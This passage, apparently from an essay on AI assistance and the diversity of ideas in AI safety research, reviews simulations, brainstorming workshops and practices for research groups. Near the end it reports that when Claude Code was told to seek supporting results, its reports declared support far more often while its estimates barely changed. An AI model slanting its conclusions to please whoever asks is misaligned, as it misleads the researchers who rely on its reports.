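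Even when AI queries replaced copying, so that researchers searched for themselves as often as before, heavy use of personalised AI led the group to a poorer solution. Lost search time therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Personalised AI looked better in a newer simulation. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) let the AI advise on ten of 20 decisions. A uniform AI reduced variety by 25 per cent on average. It reliably improved the final result only when people used it moderately and at least 80 per cent of the links between decisions were within the AI's ten or within the other ten. It was more likely to hurt groups whose members could explore 15 decisions unaided than groups whose members could explore only five. The more capable groups often gained early and lost later.

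A personalised AI that recommended the single best change helped at a wide range of query rates. It helped most when researchers spent more of their own search on the decisions the AI couldn't advise on. The main results used a more rugged landscape than the earlier simulation, with a *K* of 9 instead of 5, which may explain the contrast between them. When O'Brien and colleagues raised *K* to 10 in their simulation, frequent use of personalised AI became beneficial there too. But the two simulations differ in several other ways, so the cause is uncertain.

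Several assumptions drive these results:

- The researchers can tell at once, and without error, whether a suggestion improves their score. A bad suggestion costs them only one round. Fazelpour and colleagues expect real costs to be much higher, and this applies strongly to safety questions that have no quick test.
- The personalised AI knows the true score of every change it considers. The newer simulation includes a version that sometimes recommends a random change. It did only slightly worse, but the researchers could still spot its mistakes immediately.
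- The uniform AI has no ideas of its own and only spreads what the leaders are already doing. Earlier simulations had shown that too much copying makes a group settle too soon, so some of the harm is built in. Real models can also find things that nobody in the field has tried.
- The query rate never changes. Real researchers would probably ask less often once the answers stopped helping.

The simulated researchers also never become fixated, forget a wrong approach or take a break, so the study tests variety, not incubation. The results make it plausible that a group can use AI too much even if the advice is good, but the percentages shouldn't guide policy.

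If we apply the newer simulation to safety research, what matters is how cleanly a problem splits into separate parts. Ruth can choose a faster way to run her detector without rethinking anything else. But her view of what counts as a false statement affects her data, her detector and her tests, so standard advice about any one of them could easily be wrong for her.

### One person's testimony and ten workshops

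There is little direct evidence from safety research. In an online forum post, one academic described a day set aside for brainstorming an AI safety grant proposal. The lead author presented ten ideas from ChatGPT as the starting point. When people suggested others, they were told that the ideas were already settled, and the final document was almost identical to ChatGPT's first reply. The academic thought the ideas were clichéd, about six years out of date, and already carried out by other teams, but the project won funding.

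The same person reports that original proposals have fallen sharply across the field as researchers favour familiar topics such as transparency and fairness. This is one observation from someone who opposes using AI for brainstorming, and nobody has counted the proposals. We also don't know what the people in the room would have come up with on their own. The lead author's decision to close the discussion probably did as much damage as the list, and ten ideas from a senior professor might have had the same effect. But a list that takes a minute to produce makes it tempting to skip the brainstorming.

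Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, tested AI help on a task close to safety work. They ran ten workshops with 54 people, who listed the benefits and risks of an AI system and ways to reduce the risks. Six teams discussed a chatbot that offers companionship, and four discussed a system for allocating kidney transplants. Half the teams had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, which gave hints when asked, grouped ideas and found real incidents. People who worked in law or AI engineering rated the results:

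| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits, risks and remedies listed | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |
| Plausibility of risks (1 to 5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Uniqueness of risks (1 to 3) | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| Effectiveness of remedies (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.40 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Comfort using or recommending the system (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 1.97 | 2.58 | 2.63 |

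The teams working on the chatbot gained most clearly from AI. With it they listed 48 per cent more items, and raters found those items more plausible, more likely and easier to apply, but not generally more creative. For the kidney system, most ratings hardly differed. Teams with AI listed risks more specific to the system and slightly more effective remedies, but their benefits were less specific. Govers and colleagues write that the kidney teams with AI listed 22 per cent more items, although the counts in their results table give 41 per cent.

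They suggest that AI helps less where deep expertise matters. That is plausible, but only one team worked under each combination of topic, brainstorming method and AI access. Because five people rated each of a team's many ideas, one lively team could produce a difference that looks significant. The raters also weren't required to have medical knowledge, so they may have missed real differences in the kidney ideas.

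The risks people identified themselves tended to concern whole systems and long periods, while the AI's mostly concerned failures of the model. A group that let the AI lead might therefore miss slower and broader harms. Teams assessing a chatbot with AI help also became less anxious and more comfortable recommending it, despite having listed more risks. Their greater comfort may have been justified, since they also had more remedies. But a safety group should be wary of a tool that reassures people about the system they are assessing.

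### What a research group could do

A group could ask everyone to write a first proposal alone, before seeing anyone else's or consulting AI. Experimenters have tested parts of this practice. People who had to think of three ideas before using AI felt more ownership of their work, though it wasn't clearly more original. In the workshops, one participant said nobody on the team had wanted to use the AI before coming up with their own ideas. But the teams chose this order themselves, so the workshops don't show that it helped. Nobody appears to have tested this practice on full research proposals, and the claim that it would keep a safety group's proposals varied is an inference, though a fairly strong one.

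*TASTE* tested a similar routine for judging proposals. Researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Among judgements that people felt strongly about, agreement with researchers outside the pair rose from 59 to 68 per cent. Across all judgements, it fell from 53 to 49 per cent, so discussion didn't generally bring people closer to the views of researchers outside the pair. A group that picks projects by discussion should perhaps ask how confident each person is, and keep a proposal if one person strongly believes in it.

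A research fellowship could test the practice by randomly assigning half its new members to write a proposal before using AI, but this level of disagreement would make quality ratings so noisy that a real improvement might not show. Measuring how much the proposals differ from one another would probably give a clearer answer.

Time away from prompts has less direct support. Nobody appears to have tested it on AI safety researchers, so any benefit for them is inferred. But the need for it may be growing. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Someone with that much unread output will find it hard to set a problem aside.

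A group's rule should protect time away from the problem rather than time away from AI, since using AI on another project may still work as a break. Fazelpour and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries, which could slow a group's convergence but wouldn't give anyone a break. A group could instead let agents run for an afternoon and wait until the next morning to look at the results. This would slow the work somewhat, so it makes more sense when people are choosing a project than when they are running a long series of tests.

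The evidence for giving different models to different people is mixed. A mixture of models from four companies once produced product ideas almost as varied as those of students. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each analyse the same data 20 times to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied. Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams. Claude Code tried nearly three times as many analyses as Codex, and it often used a type of statistical model that Codex rarely used.

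Those agents had a fixed question, so the experiment shows variety in how they answered it, not in what they would choose to study. On research ideas, nine models from several companies all leaned towards connecting separate lines of work. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025) offers a likely reason: models learn from overlapping data and so pick up similar views of what makes a good hypothesis. Using different models may therefore add some variety, but less than their number suggests. It would also make a group less dependent on one company's view of safety, though nobody has measured that benefit.

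The older simulation suggests going further and having half the group work without AI. No experiment has tested this on real research groups. The people without AI might resent the arrangement or use AI secretly, and the group would work somewhat more slowly. Rotating might be easier, with each person starting one project in four without AI.

Almost no one has tested the practice of keeping written records of where research ideas came from. A group could record who had each idea, what they were doing at the time, which model they had consulted and what they asked it. These records wouldn't make anyone more original, but after a year the group might discover that, say, five of its eight projects began with suggestions from the same model.

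The exact prompt is worth keeping, because a colleague who reads only the AI's report cannot tell how the prompt may have affected its conclusion. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of its reports that declared support rose from 10 to 90 per cent, while its estimates hardly changed.

People would need to make these notes the same day. Examples can influence people without their noticing, so they are unlikely to remember months later which suggestion affected them. Some may also be reluctant to admit that an AI gave them their best idea. A group will get more honest records if it uses them to study its habits rather than to decide who deserves credit.
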